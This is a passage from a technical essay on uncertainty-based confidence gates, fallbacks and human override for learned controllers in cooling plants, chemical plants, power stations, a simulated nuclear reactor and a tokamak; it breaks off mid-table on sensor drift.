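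The operators found that this took too much effort, and by 2018 Google had a system that controlled the cooling directly. For every potential action it calculated a confidence that the action was good, and it dropped the actions with low confidence. Gamble and Gao list this among eight safety mechanisms:

- uncertainty estimation, so that only high-confidence actions go ahead
- two-layer verification, in which the AI system in the cloud checks an action against the operators' limits and the local control system checks it again
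- continuous monitoring for broken limits
- automatic failover to a neutral state if the AI does break a limit
- smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes
- constant communication between the cloud and the equipment
- rules and heuristics as a backup when the AI is not in control
- a human override at any time

Only the first of these responds to the models' uncertainty. Verification enforces hard limits, and the rest mostly help detect problems and hand over control. If the data centres stayed safe, any of the other seven could have been the reason.

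Gamble and Gao don't define confidence or report a threshold, a veto rate or any test of the system with the gate switched off. "Confidence that this is a good action" could refer to the energy prediction, the safety limits or both. Over nine months, the improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% to around 30%, while the training set grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. More data should have lowered the uncertainty scores and let more actions through, which may explain part of the improvement, but nobody outside Google can tell whether it does without a veto rate.

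One of the operators was amazed that the system had learned to make colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A strict novelty gate could easily have blocked this useful strategy because it was unusual. Either the models were already confident about it, or the gate allowed it once they had more data.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from the rewards that follow its actions, while predictive control uses a model to plan ahead. Google did develop a data-driven predictive controller for data-centre cooling around the same time. The distinction makes little difference to the gate, because predicting the results of many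 actions and discarding the doubtful ones works the same way with both kinds of controller.

### One control step in BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues say the core of BCOOLER is similar to the algorithm in Google's data centres, so their paper is the best public guide to how the 2018 gate may have worked.

When BCOOLER receives its 50 readings, the software fills any gap left by a brief sensor dropout with an earlier value, so the networks may be working with a slightly outdated state. Hand-written rules then decide how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues took this decision away from the networks because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, while the networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. The gate has the same 15-minute horizon, so the score does not account for problems that a setting causes an hour later.

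Next the software generates candidates for the other settings. A few are further from the current values, but most are close, so the search is fairly cautious even before the gate acts. Even four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations, but the limits on actions reduce this to roughly 100,000. If more remain, the software keeps a random sample of about that size.

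The ten networks each make 25 predictions per candidate, for a total of 25 million in about a minute. The pessimistic filter then removes every candidate that violates any of the 24 limits.

Suppose two candidates survive. The networks predict 500 kW for the first with a spread of 10 kW, and 495 kW for the second with a spread of 30 kW. In an ordinary step, BCOOLER adds the spread to the prediction, which gives 510 and 525 kW, and picks the first. In an exploratory step, it subtracts the spread, which gives 490 and 465 kW and favours the second.

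About 14 of the 288 steps in a day are exploratory. BCOOLER doesn't simply take the best candidate in these steps but draws one at random, with

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × score(*a*)),

where the score is minus the adjusted energy and β is 0.01. If the scores are in kilowatts, the second candidate is 28% likelier than the first. But the networks were trained on standardised values, and if the scores are in those units, even a gap of six standard deviations makes a candidate only 6% likelier. Exploration would then be almost a random draw from the candidates that passed the filter.

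BCOOLER penalises disagreement between its networks in most steps but rewards it in a few to gather data on unfamiliar actions. If a gate only penalised such actions, the plant would never produce the data that could show them to be harmless. BCOOLER retrains its networks every day, so an action it tries at noon can reduce their disagreement about similar actions by the next day.

Exploration can't correct every false veto, however, because exploratory actions have to pass the filter too. If the networks' predictions disagree for a water temperature near its limit, BCOOLER doesn't try the action and so gets no direct evidence that it was safe.

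### When no candidate survives

The plant's old rules take over again when no candidate passes the filter or when BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance. Luo's team and Trane, which provided the building management system, could also switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane had to flip a switch by hand to turn it back on.

Removing a single candidate has almost no effect if a similar one remains, and nobody needs to notice. But if the gate removes all of them, the plant loses BCOOLER's savings until a person responds. The manual switch does prevent rapid switching back and forth between the two controllers.

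Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER's list of actions was sometimes empty because its limits conflicted with each other, rather than because of missing knowledge. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and it was hard to list them all in advance. Several times, the old rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them, so the team worked with Trane to relax those limits. They also found faulty sensor data when they investigated other shutdowns. Vetoes in an early deployment may therefore reveal more about the engineers' specification than about the networks.

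Rawat calls the pessimistic margin "the guardrail" and notes that the limits hold if the prediction model is right, but if the predictions were exactly right, the plant wouldn't need a margin. Luo and colleagues say they designed BCOOLER to satisfy the limits if its model is correct, and added manual adjustments where that wasn't enough. They could accept this reliance on the model partly because the plants tolerated small violations.

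### Two live trials

Each of the two trials lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller could still be affecting the plant. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

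BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The team had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. These results are strong evidence by the standards of the field, because many studies of learned cooling control use only a simulator or compare two different periods.

The more relevant result for the gate is that BCOOLER kept to its limits about as often as the old rules did. Both controllers broke some limits that were too tight. The result is good for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how often BCOOLER would have broken the limits without the margin for disagreement. Luo and colleagues didn't test any component by removing it, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. To compare two versions, they would have had to run both for long enough to cover a range of conditions, while the weather,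 the equipment and the sensors kept changing.

The alternating-day design could in principle test a gate by including the spread one day and ignoring it the next. But a three-month trial would give each version only about 45 days. If the ungated version causes one serious failure a month, it would cause 1.5 on average in that time, with a 22% chance of causing none. If it caused none, even a perfect gate would appear to have no effect. A test that counted small violations would need less time but would be less informative about serious ones.

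Without running an extra trial, the engineers could count the steps at which the candidate with the best energy score had a mean prediction within the limits but failed once they added the spread. This would show how often the gate changed the decision, but not whether the change prevented any harm. Luo and colleagues do not report this count.

The count could also help explain why BCOOLER saved most in cool weather at low loads and least in hot weather at high loads. Luo and colleagues plausibly suggest that equipment running near its maximum leaves less room for optimisation. The filter may also have contributed, because hot, busy hours probably bring the water closer to its limits and leave fewer candidates with enough margin. If so, the gate reduces savings on the days when the plant uses the most electricity.

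### Networks that ignored the controller's actions

The early models often failed to account for the settings at all. The old rules were deterministic, so many settings stayed the same throughout the historical data, and the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather, the load and the other readings. Their errors on that data were still small because the settings hardly varied.

A network that doesn't use the action makes the same prediction for every candidate. Suppose all ten networks predict a peak water temperature of about 44.2°F, with a spread of 0.2°F, whether the chiller setpoint is 42°F or 50°F. The filter computes 44.4°F for both and accepts both. The spread is equally small for all 100,000 candidates, so the filter can't use it to tell a normal setting from an unsafe one.

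In the pump example, the copies disagreed about a flow that had never changed, but the amount of disagreement depended only on their starting weights. BCOOLER's networks may have started with weights too small to produce noticeable disagreement. Luo and colleagues report that the predictions didn't respond to the actions, but they don't report how much the networks disagreed.

They found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as it should. They learned what changes to expect from cooling experts and historical data. For example, in mild weather the plant used more energy with two chillers than with one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. To test a model on this, they took a real data point with two chillers, changed the number to one and compared the predicted change in energy use with the known one.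 The early models' predictions didn't change at all in such tests.

The team collected a few dozen of these relationships and combined the tests into one number. For each relationship *r* and data point *d*, they computed

|predicted change − expected change| / *n*ᵣ,

where *n*ᵣ puts the different relationships on a common scale, and then averaged over everything. This average became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The tests could expose an error that all ten networks shared because they brought in knowledge from outside the ensemble. They cover only relationships that somebody already understands, however, so an unexpected interaction between two pumps could still go unnoticed.

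To fix the models, the team gave each group of predictions its own small set of inputs, chosen with expert help. They kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. They accepted that the ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse in exchange for models that responded to the actions.

The fix also limits what the gate can detect. If the networks that predict a flow rate don't receive the chiller setpoint as an input, even a very unusual setpoint can't make their predictions differ. This is a problem only if the experts are wrong and the setpoint does affect the flow rate, because then the gate will miss that effect just as the networks do.

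Even then, the models failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation and discarding the data from the old rules, which was about ten times larger. They think the old rules had tied the settings so closely to conditions that the models couldn't separate their effects. With this training set, the spread should be low for actions like those BCOOLER has tried, and a standard action under the old rules may count as unfamiliar.

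Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulated office, where the models stayed inaccurate in rare states even with years of data. Their Gaussian process becomes less certain away from its data, but fitting one usually involves estimating how much each input matters, so the fitted model could also give no weight to a setting that hardly ever changed.

### Later systems in data centres

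More recent deployments are larger, but their public descriptions contain less about uncertainty. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran in a commercial data centre in China. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, and its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres.

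Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google posts, now runs Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for cooling. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) covers four chiller plants at a pharmaceutical site in Pennsylvania. Phaidra (2026) covers liquid cooling for AI computers at the cloud company CoreWeave and in an NVIDIA cluster.

| System | What the controller sets | Role of uncertainty | Reported result |
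|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Fan speeds and valve openings | Distance from the data shapes training only | 14–21% energy savings |
| Meta | Supply airflow | Not mentioned | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water |
| Phaidra at Merck | Chiller-plant setpoints | Not mentioned | AI in control 84% of the time by the end of 2022 |
| Phaidra at CoreWeave and NVIDIA | Setpoints of the coolant units | Not mentioned | 75–80% less temperature overshoot |

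A company's announcement can easily leave out a gate that the product has, so "not mentioned" is weak evidence that there isn't one.

#### Caution during training

Zhan and colleagues trained their controller entirely on logs, a method called offline reinforcement learning. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

λ*Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)² − ℓ.

Here *Q* is the estimated long-term reward, which combines low energy use with safe temperatures, *a* is the action in the logs and λ is a weight. The squared term pulls the policy towards what the old controllers did. Under the laws of physics, the model's forward and backward predictions should match, and the last term, ℓ, penalises actions for which they don't. Zhan and colleagues added it because staying close to the data makes a policy too conservative when the data are narrow.

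All of this happens before deployment. In operation, the policy produces an action for any state it receives, and the software writes that action directly to the air-cooling units. Zhan and colleagues do not describe any check on whether the state resembles the logs.

The software averages each action with the four before it. If the policy raises a fan speed from 40% to 60% and keeps it there, the fan gets 44, 48, 52, 56 and then 60% over five steps. The averaging works like a downgrade applied to every action, whatever the uncertainty. It reduces the effect of a single bad command, but it also delays the full response to a real emergency by 20 minutes.

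The data centre's operator also limited how many cooling units the policy could control. At first it controlled only four of the 10 or 11 units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. The operator later allowed six units and then all of them. Controlling only some of the units limits the damage from any error, including errors the models make with high confidence, which a confidence gate can't catch.

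There were no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours (about 83 days) of operation. Assuming that violations are independent, this is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one every four weeks. The comparison of energy use is also weaker than BCOOLER's. Zhan and colleagues compared periods with similar server loads, or two weeks of one controller with the following two weeks of the other, instead of alternating controllers by day.

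They also built a test rig with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit, where they could try methods too risky for the data centre. One was conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the training data. It performed poorly on temperature safety, while their own method stayed within the limit in every six-hour run. Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions during training was evidently not enough to keep the servers cool. That fits the weakness of the second premise, since a familiar action can still let the room get too warm. The runs were short, though, and the result may partly reflect how well each method suited a small dataset.

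#### Simulated experience

Meta instead tries to train its policy on a wider range of situations, so that fewer are unfamiliar. Its engineers built a physics-based simulator of a data centre and trained the policy there, including on conditions that had never occurred in the real buildings. The policy then set the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions, and temperatures stayed within specification.

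This makes the simulator the main source of risk. If it is wrong about how hot air recirculates on humid days, the policy may have trained on thousands of simulated humid days and learned the wrong response. A novelty score based on the simulated data would still rate a humid day as familiar. A better gate for this kind of controller would compare the simulator's predicted temperatures with the measured ones, although it could do so only after an action.

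#### Operators as the gate

At Merck, people did the gating at first. During a month-long demonstration at one chiller plant in 2021, staff reviewed each recommendation and gave Phaidra feedback when they didn't carry one out. The plant used 16.2% less energy than under the old rules. Phaidra then moved to autonomous control at all four plants, and the results were less impressive. Phaidra attributes this to poor coordination between the connected plants, and added a fifth controller to balance the load among them. Because the human check ended at the same time as three more plants joined, its effect can't be determined from these figures.

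The 16% of the time when the AI was off is not a veto rate either, because operators can take over whenever they like, for example to service or replace equipment.

Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024) describes the intended safeguards more fully, through a fictional operator's diary. The staff set tight limits for the first few months and loosen them later. The old rules check every setpoint and take back control if the connection fails. These safeguards are hard limits and handbacks, not confidence gates. The operator also notices the AI testing the edges of its limits, because the most efficient settings are usually there. Loosening the limits therefore moves the plant into conditions where the AI's models have less data, which is when a confidence gate would be most useful.

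Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Phaidra's dashboards show operators a confidence interval for every action and that the system reverts to the original controls if sensors drift. These claims come from an investor profile rather than a technical description. A displayed interval can prevent an action only if an operator is watching and knows how wide an interval is cause for concern.

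#### A fallback that reacts too late

When a large AI training job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes, and by then the processors may have to slow down to avoid overheating. Phaidra's controller at CoreWeave reads the computers' power draw and adjusts the cooling within ten seconds.

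A good gate for this system would be hard to design. The uncertainty score would probably be highest during an unusually large jump in power, and vetoing the learned controller then would hand control to one that responds minutes too late. Waiting for several high scores in a row reduces false alarms elsewhere, but here it would use up much of the time the learned controller saves.

Operators have traditionally allowed for the slow response by keeping the coolant colder than necessary. Phaidra proposes running the coolant warmer, because its controller can handle the spikes, and using the saved electricity for computing. This would make the old controller a less safe fallback, even though the controller itself had not changed, because it would start from warmer coolant and have less time to react. Engineers would first need to test the old controller at the higher temperature with a full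 jump in load.

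## Confidence gates in chemical, power and fusion plants

Control errors can do more harm in chemical plants, power stations and fusion experiments than in cooling plants, and published accounts of confidence gates there are even rarer. Judging by their makers' descriptions, the learned controllers that now run such plants rely on hard limits, shutdown systems and operators. When engineers use a model's uncertainty, they mostly use it during training, on a simulator or on small test vehicles.

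### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control loops couldn't do this because rain and changes in air temperature kept disturbing the column. In January 2022, a learned controller called FKDPP, from the automation company Yokogawa, took over both valves. It sets the valve openings directly, whereas BCOOLER chooses setpoints for lower-level loops.

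According to Yokogawa (2022), the two companies prepared for this by training the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then checked what it would have done during past problems, and whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions on live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators also spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand. At one every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 recommendations.

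Once the controller was in charge, fixed rules limited its outputs, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. None of these measures depends on how uncertain the controller is. Yokogawa expects the controller to be robust enough to handle, to a certain extent, situations it has never encountered. Confidence gates are based on the opposite assumption, that a learned controller is least trustworthy in those situations.

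The controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch of substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year it kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, says the controller has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. If such problems occur independently, four years without one are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 16 months. Even so, the record is long for a learned controller, and it suggests that one with a narrow job can operate without a confidence gate.

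Some of the credit belongs to the engineers who revised the controller. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model remained usable after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, so it is unclear how much change any single version has had to handle.

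During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The operators were acting as novelty detectors, but stopping the AI would probably have been a false veto, since the column stayed stable and the product was good. Plant staff say they can always go back to normal operation. For these two valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand again, since the conventional loops had never managed to control them. Operators who have rarely adjusted them by hand for four years may be a weaker fallback than they were in 2022.

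### A requirement to recognise unknown conditions

The Japanese oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks came closer to specifying a gate. A council of three Japanese ministries published the second edition of its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The practical examples from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency include a system from the two companies that would operate a plant directly. Its requirements include displaying the message "this is an unknown field" when conditions are outside its trained range, and keeping the rate at which it mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones below a certain level.

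The second requirement is useful because it limits missed detections. But both requirements are design targets, and the example gives no figure or test result. The message also only informs people, and the requirement doesn't stop the controller's output from reaching the plant while the message is showing. Yokogawa's entry in the same collection, written when operators still made the final decision, lists only limits on the output and accurate predictions as requirements.

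ENEOS and Preferred Networks have since put two AI systems into continuous operation at a refinery in Kawasaki. The first has run a butadiene unit since January 2023, as Preferred Networks announced in *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023). The second has run a crude-oil distillation unit since January 2024. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024), the second system monitors 24 key quantities, adjusts 13 valves at once, and keeps the unit stable when the refinery switches crude oils. Such a switch would test the "unknown field" message well, since an unusual crude could be unlike anything in the training data. The 2024 announcement doesn't mention the message or a fallback controller.

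Evonik reported in November 2026 that its COMPAS system recommends settings for plants in Marl and Antwerp. Operators at the chemical company Evonik Oxeno make the final decision. The engineers trained the system's models on more than a million simulated operating states because historical data cover only a fraction of the possible states. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%, partly because the plants ran closer to the product specification, with a smaller safety margin than is traditional. An estimate of the prediction's error would be particularly useful there, because the result depends more on the prediction when the margin is smaller.

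### Filtering the training data for coal-fired boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used uncertainty explicitly, but only during training. Some of its researchers later built the data-centre controller that learned entirely from logs. DeepThermal recommends settings for about 100 control variables across the coal mills, air valves and fans of large power-station boilers. The researchers had only one or two years of useful logs per plant, so they trained a neural network *f* to simulate the boiler and then trained the controller on it. Two filters reduce the risk that the simulator's errors distort what the controller learns.

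The first filter adds small random disturbances ε to a state and action and measures how much the prediction varies:

*u* = Var[*f*((*s*, *a*) + ε) − *f*(*s*, *a*)].

Training discards a simulated example if *u* is above a threshold. However, *u* measures how sensitive the simulator is to disturbances, which is different from how uncertain its predictions are. For a linear model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and disturbances with variance σ², *u* is σ²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) everywhere, inside and outside the data. If a model ignores a setting, as BCOOLER's early networks did, disturbing that setting doesn't change its prediction, so the model appears certain.

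The second filter covers part of this gap. A variational autoencoder estimates how common each pair of state and action is in the real logs. If this familiarity score *p* is below a threshold *l*, the reward *r* shrinks to

*r* / (1 + κ(*l* − *p*)).

Zhan and colleagues used κ = 5 in their benchmark tests. At that value, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The controller can still learn an unfamiliar action, but only if the simulator predicts an unusually good result.

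Both thresholds are percentiles of the scores on real data. In the benchmarks, the sensitivity threshold was either the 40th or the 70th percentile, so 60% or 30% of the real examples would have failed the filter. This is acceptable in training, where discarding a simulated example does little harm. A run-time gate with the same threshold would block a large share of ordinary decisions.

Zhan and colleagues tested different thresholds on a simulated running robot. The looser sensitivity threshold worked better when the data were varied enough to train a good simulator, and otherwise the stricter one did. They report no such comparison on a boiler.

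In the power station, the controller's recommendations appear on a screen and operators decide whether to follow them. The screen marks a value in red if the current setting is far from the recommended one and in yellow if the gap is moderate, so the biggest changes look the most urgent. If the controller recommends a large change because it is wrong about an unfamiliar coal, the red marking encourages the operator to follow the mistaken recommendation, whereas a confidence gate would discourage it.

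DeepThermal has run at four power stations. In published tests of roughly one to two hours each, combustion efficiency peaked 0.3 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. Normal fluctuation may account for part of that gain, because the figures use the best value from each test. Tests this short also can't show how the system behaves in rare conditions.

### Tightening the limits instead of vetoing

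A controller can also use uncertainty estimates at run time without vetoing actions. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again from the new measurements. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) combines an ordinary model of the system with a Gaussian process that learns that model's errors. The Gaussian process also supplies a variance for each prediction, and the controller keeps further from its limits where that variance is high.

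Suppose that the state *x*ᵢ, *i* steps ahead, must satisfy *h*ᵀ*x*ᵢ ≤ *b* with a probability of at least *p*, where *h* picks out the quantity with the limit *b*. If the prediction is normally distributed with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, this is equivalent to

*h*ᵀμᵢ ≤ *b* − Φ⁻¹(*p*) √(*h*ᵀΣᵢ*h*).

For a single temperature with standard deviation σᵢ, the right-hand side simplifies to *b* − Φ⁻¹(*p*)σᵢ. This is the same pessimistic filter that BCOOLER uses, applied to every step of a plan.

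In an invented example, a chemical reactor must stay below 180°C with a probability of 97.7% at each step, which makes the multiple Φ⁻¹(*p*) equal to 2. At each step, 90% of any existing error carries over, and an independent error is added with a standard deviation of 1°C under familiar conditions and 3°C under unfamiliar ones. The variance then follows σ²ᵢ₊₁ = 0.81σ²ᵢ + 1 under familiar conditions and σ²ᵢ₊₁ = 0.81σ²ᵢ + 9 under unfamiliar ones.

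| Steps ahead | Spread, familiar | Tightened limit, familiar | Spread, unfamiliar | Tightened limit, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0°C | 178.0°C | 3.0°C | 174.0°C |
| 2 | 1.3°C | 177.3°C | 4.0°C | 171.9°C |
| 3 | 1.6°C | 176.9°C | 4.7°C | 170.6°C |

In unfamiliar conditions, the controller keeps running the reactor, but a few degrees cooler. By contrast, a yes-or-no gate that vetoes any action with a spread above 2°C would block an unfamiliar action with a predicted temperature of 150°C, even though that is ten standard deviations below the limit. It would also allow an action with a spread of 1.9°C and a predicted temperature of 179.5°C, which has a 40% chance of exceeding the limit. The tightened limit correctly allows the first action and blocks the second, provided that the spread is accurate.

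But tightening can also end in a veto. If the reaction also stops below 165°C, the predicted temperature has to lie between 165 + 2σ and 180 − 2σ. That becomes impossible once σ exceeds 3.75°C, which happens at the second step under unfamiliar conditions. The optimiser may find a plan that stays closer to the data, but if it can't, another controller has to take over.

Hewing and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on remote-controlled race cars. It improved performance and safety compared with a controller that used only the ordinary model. The Gaussian process made the predictions more accurate and the controller more cautious, so this comparison doesn't show how much the caution contributed.

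*Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that most guarantees assume a known noise distribution, and that margins are often larger than necessary, which raises costs. Its method learns the smallest sufficient margin by treating the choice as a yes-or-no prediction problem, and in numerical experiments it had a lower average cost than three other approaches. On a real plant, however, the method would need data from trials in which limits were broken. At a violation rate of 2.3%, engineers would need about 130 trials to see three violations.

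### Comparing prediction with observation in a nuclear reactor

*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes NAMAC, which recommends actions to reactor operators. NAMAC has the most explicit run-time check among these cases, but it has run only on a simulator. It was tested on a model of the sodium-cooled Experimental Breeder Reactor II. In the test accident, one of the two main sodium pumps loses speed and the fuel starts to heat up.

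No sensor measures the hottest temperature in the fuel, so NAMAC first estimates it with a neural network from three sodium temperatures. A second network predicts how high the fuel temperature will rise for each possible speed of the other pump. NAMAC recommends the option with the largest margin below 685°C. If no option is safe, it calls for a SCRAM, an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

After the action, a discrepancy checker computes a transition score by comparing the second network's prediction with the first network's running estimate. It triggers a SCRAM if the two differ by more than a set limit.

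When one pump slowed down as it had in the training data, NAMAC did well. It recommended running the other at 150% of normal speed and predicted that the fuel would peak at 664.1°C. In the simulation, the fuel peaked at 655.5°C, compared with 698.8°C if nobody acted. In other tests, where the pump lost speed up to ten times as fast as in training, NAMAC often predicted a safe temperature when the true one was unsafe.

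The checker exists for those cases, but Lin and colleagues left it out of these tests. They say it would detect the problem and recommend a SCRAM. That is plausible, but both of the values it compares come from neural networks trained on the same simulator. Suppose the fuel is really at 700°C, the first network estimates 672°C and the second predicted 668°C. The gap is only 4°C, so the checker does nothing. Lin and colleagues found that both networks became much less accurate outside their training data, which makes such a shared error more likely. Checking a quantity that a sensor measures directly, such as one of the sodium temperatures, would avoid this.

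The limit would also be hard to choose. In the successful test, the first network's estimate was off by as much as 13°C and the second network's prediction by 8.6°C. Errors of that size in opposite directions would produce a gap of 21.6°C with nothing wrong in the reactor, which is more than the predicted safety margin of 20.9°C.

NAMAC's strongest point is its fallback. A SCRAM only has to stop the plant, not keep it running in conditions that nobody expected, and reactor designers have planned for that shutdown from the start. A veto is worthwhile when *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*. The SCRAM fallback has a low failure probability *q* but a high running cost *c*, because every false alarm stops electricity production.

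*GURU* (2026) outlines a system for small transportable reactors in which learned models rank the options, but the final decision is based on validated physics calculations. The system is still a research direction, and only its anomaly detection has a working prototype. The physics calculations would also have to finish in time. Evonik turned to neural networks partly because its process simulations could take hours.

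### Fast control without a confidence gate

A tokamak uses magnets to confine plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) presents PACMAN, a framework for running learned models on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. In one experiment, a controller trained by reinforcement learning set the heating systems' power. Others adjusted the plasma's density and rotation or predicted instabilities.

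In each cycle, PACMAN collects the measurements and checks them for errors. It might check that a temperature is above zero, that a reading is recent, or that the calculation of the plasma's shape has converged. The learned models then make predictions, which controllers turn into commands. If an essential measurement is missing, the models and controllers that need it don't run. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither. Finally, it clamps every command to a fixed range, including those for heating power, gas-valve voltages and coil currents.

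The input checks detect broken data but not unfamiliar data. A recent, positive temperature profile passes even if the plasma is unlike any in the training set. The clamps keep each command within its range but don't block harmful combinations of permitted commands. Rothstein and colleagues report the controllers' results but not how often the checks and clamps activated.

PACMAN responds to the predicted probability of a tearing mode, an instability that disrupts the magnetic structure of the plasma. Above 10%, one microwave heater aims its beam where the instability would form. Above 20%, a second heater does the same, and more follow at higher probabilities. The response is gradual, like tightening a limit, but the probability doesn't measure how uncertain the model's estimate is. The model could output a probability of 2% even for a plasma unlike any in its training data.

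In another experiment, the researchers decided before the plasma run which model outputs to use. Their model could recognise five types of wave, but they passed only two to the controller, partly because of how accurate the model had been on past data. This protects against outputs that are generally unreliable, but it can't detect when a usually reliable output is wrong during a particular run.

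The reinforcement-learning controller has enough computing time for a proper gate. It takes 0.8 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle, so running ten copies one after another would take only 8 milliseconds, although memory might be a problem. The density and rotation controller takes about 15 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond cycle, which leaves too little time for ten copies.

Deciding what should happen after a veto is harder. When PACMAN detects an error, it sends no new command, but Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could shut the plasma down in a controlled way. A gate that only withheld doubtful commands would have the same weakness as the current error checks. It would withhold commands mostly in unusual conditions, when the plasma may most need a response. The gate proposed for the particle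 accelerator, by contrast, can hand over to another controller.

### When a person can take over

A handover works only if

detection time + decision time + response time of the equipment < time until the plant can't recover.

gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that PACMAN can predict a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead. The mirrors that aim the microwave beams take around 100 milliseconds to have an effect, so there are about 100 milliseconds left to decide. PACMAN's usual cycle of 20 milliseconds allows five decisions in that time. Rothstein told gHale that a very focused operator responds on the order of seconds, so a person who took two seconds would be 20 times too slow.

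In the reactor accident, the fuel temperature peaked 53.5 seconds after the pump began to fail if no action was taken, and NAMAC spent the first 10 seconds collecting data. An operator would have had less than 44 seconds to read the recommendation, judge it and act, since the temperature passed its limit before it peaked. That may be enough time to press a shutdown button but not to work out why two neural networks disagree. Lin and colleagues' test didn't include this delay, because they paused the simulator while NAMAC did its calculations and assumed that its recommendation took effect immediately.

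Operators on the Yokkaichi column used to make a decision every 15 minutes, so they had time to notice an odd valve movement and phone a colleague about it.

A controller that makes decisions more often also gets more false vetoes. Suppose a gate wrongly vetoes 0.1% of decisions. The table uses the sampling interval of DeepThermal's data for the boiler and the operators' old routine for the column.

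| Plant | Time between decisions | Average time between false vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| DIII-D tokamak | 20 milliseconds | 20 seconds |
| Coal-fired boiler | 20–30 seconds | 6–8 hours |
| Chilled-water plant | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Yokkaichi column | 15 minutes | 10 days |

An operator could investigate every veto on the column, but not on the tokamak, even if the plasma could be paused. In a fast plant, the fallback after a veto has to be automatic. People can still choose the goals and limits beforehand and study the data afterwards. PACMAN helps by reporting failed measurements to the control room, so that staff can fix them before the next experiment.

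Engineers can confirm a gate's false-veto rate sooner when the controller makes decisions faster. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean decisions, which would take months in a chilled-water plant but only ten minutes of plasma at 50 decisions a second. Because successive plasma measurements are much alike, engineers would need more than ten minutes, spread over many different experiments, but they could still finish far sooner than in a chilled-water plant.

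## Calibration when the plant and its sensors drift

Engineers choose a gate's threshold from past data so that it blocks, say, 1% of harmless actions or catches 90% of harmful ones. The fourth premise is that these rates still hold months later. They hold only if a given score still corresponds to the same level of danger, and changes in the plant can alter that relationship even if no one adjusts the gate.

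### How each kind of change moves the score

Drift can affect a plant's operating conditions, its response to a setting, or its sensors. The true error is the difference between the predicted and actual water temperatures, but software can compute only the measured error, which is the difference between the prediction and the sensor reading.

| Change | Example | Score before the action | True error | Likely failure of the gate |
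|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A new tenant raises the cooling load above anything in the logs | Rises | Rises if the models extrapolate badly | False vetoes |
| Plant's response | A condenser slowly fouls | Barely changes from day to day | Grows | Missed hazards |
| Sensor, gradual | The supply-water sensor starts to read low | Barely changes | Grows, while the measured error can stay small | Missed hazards |
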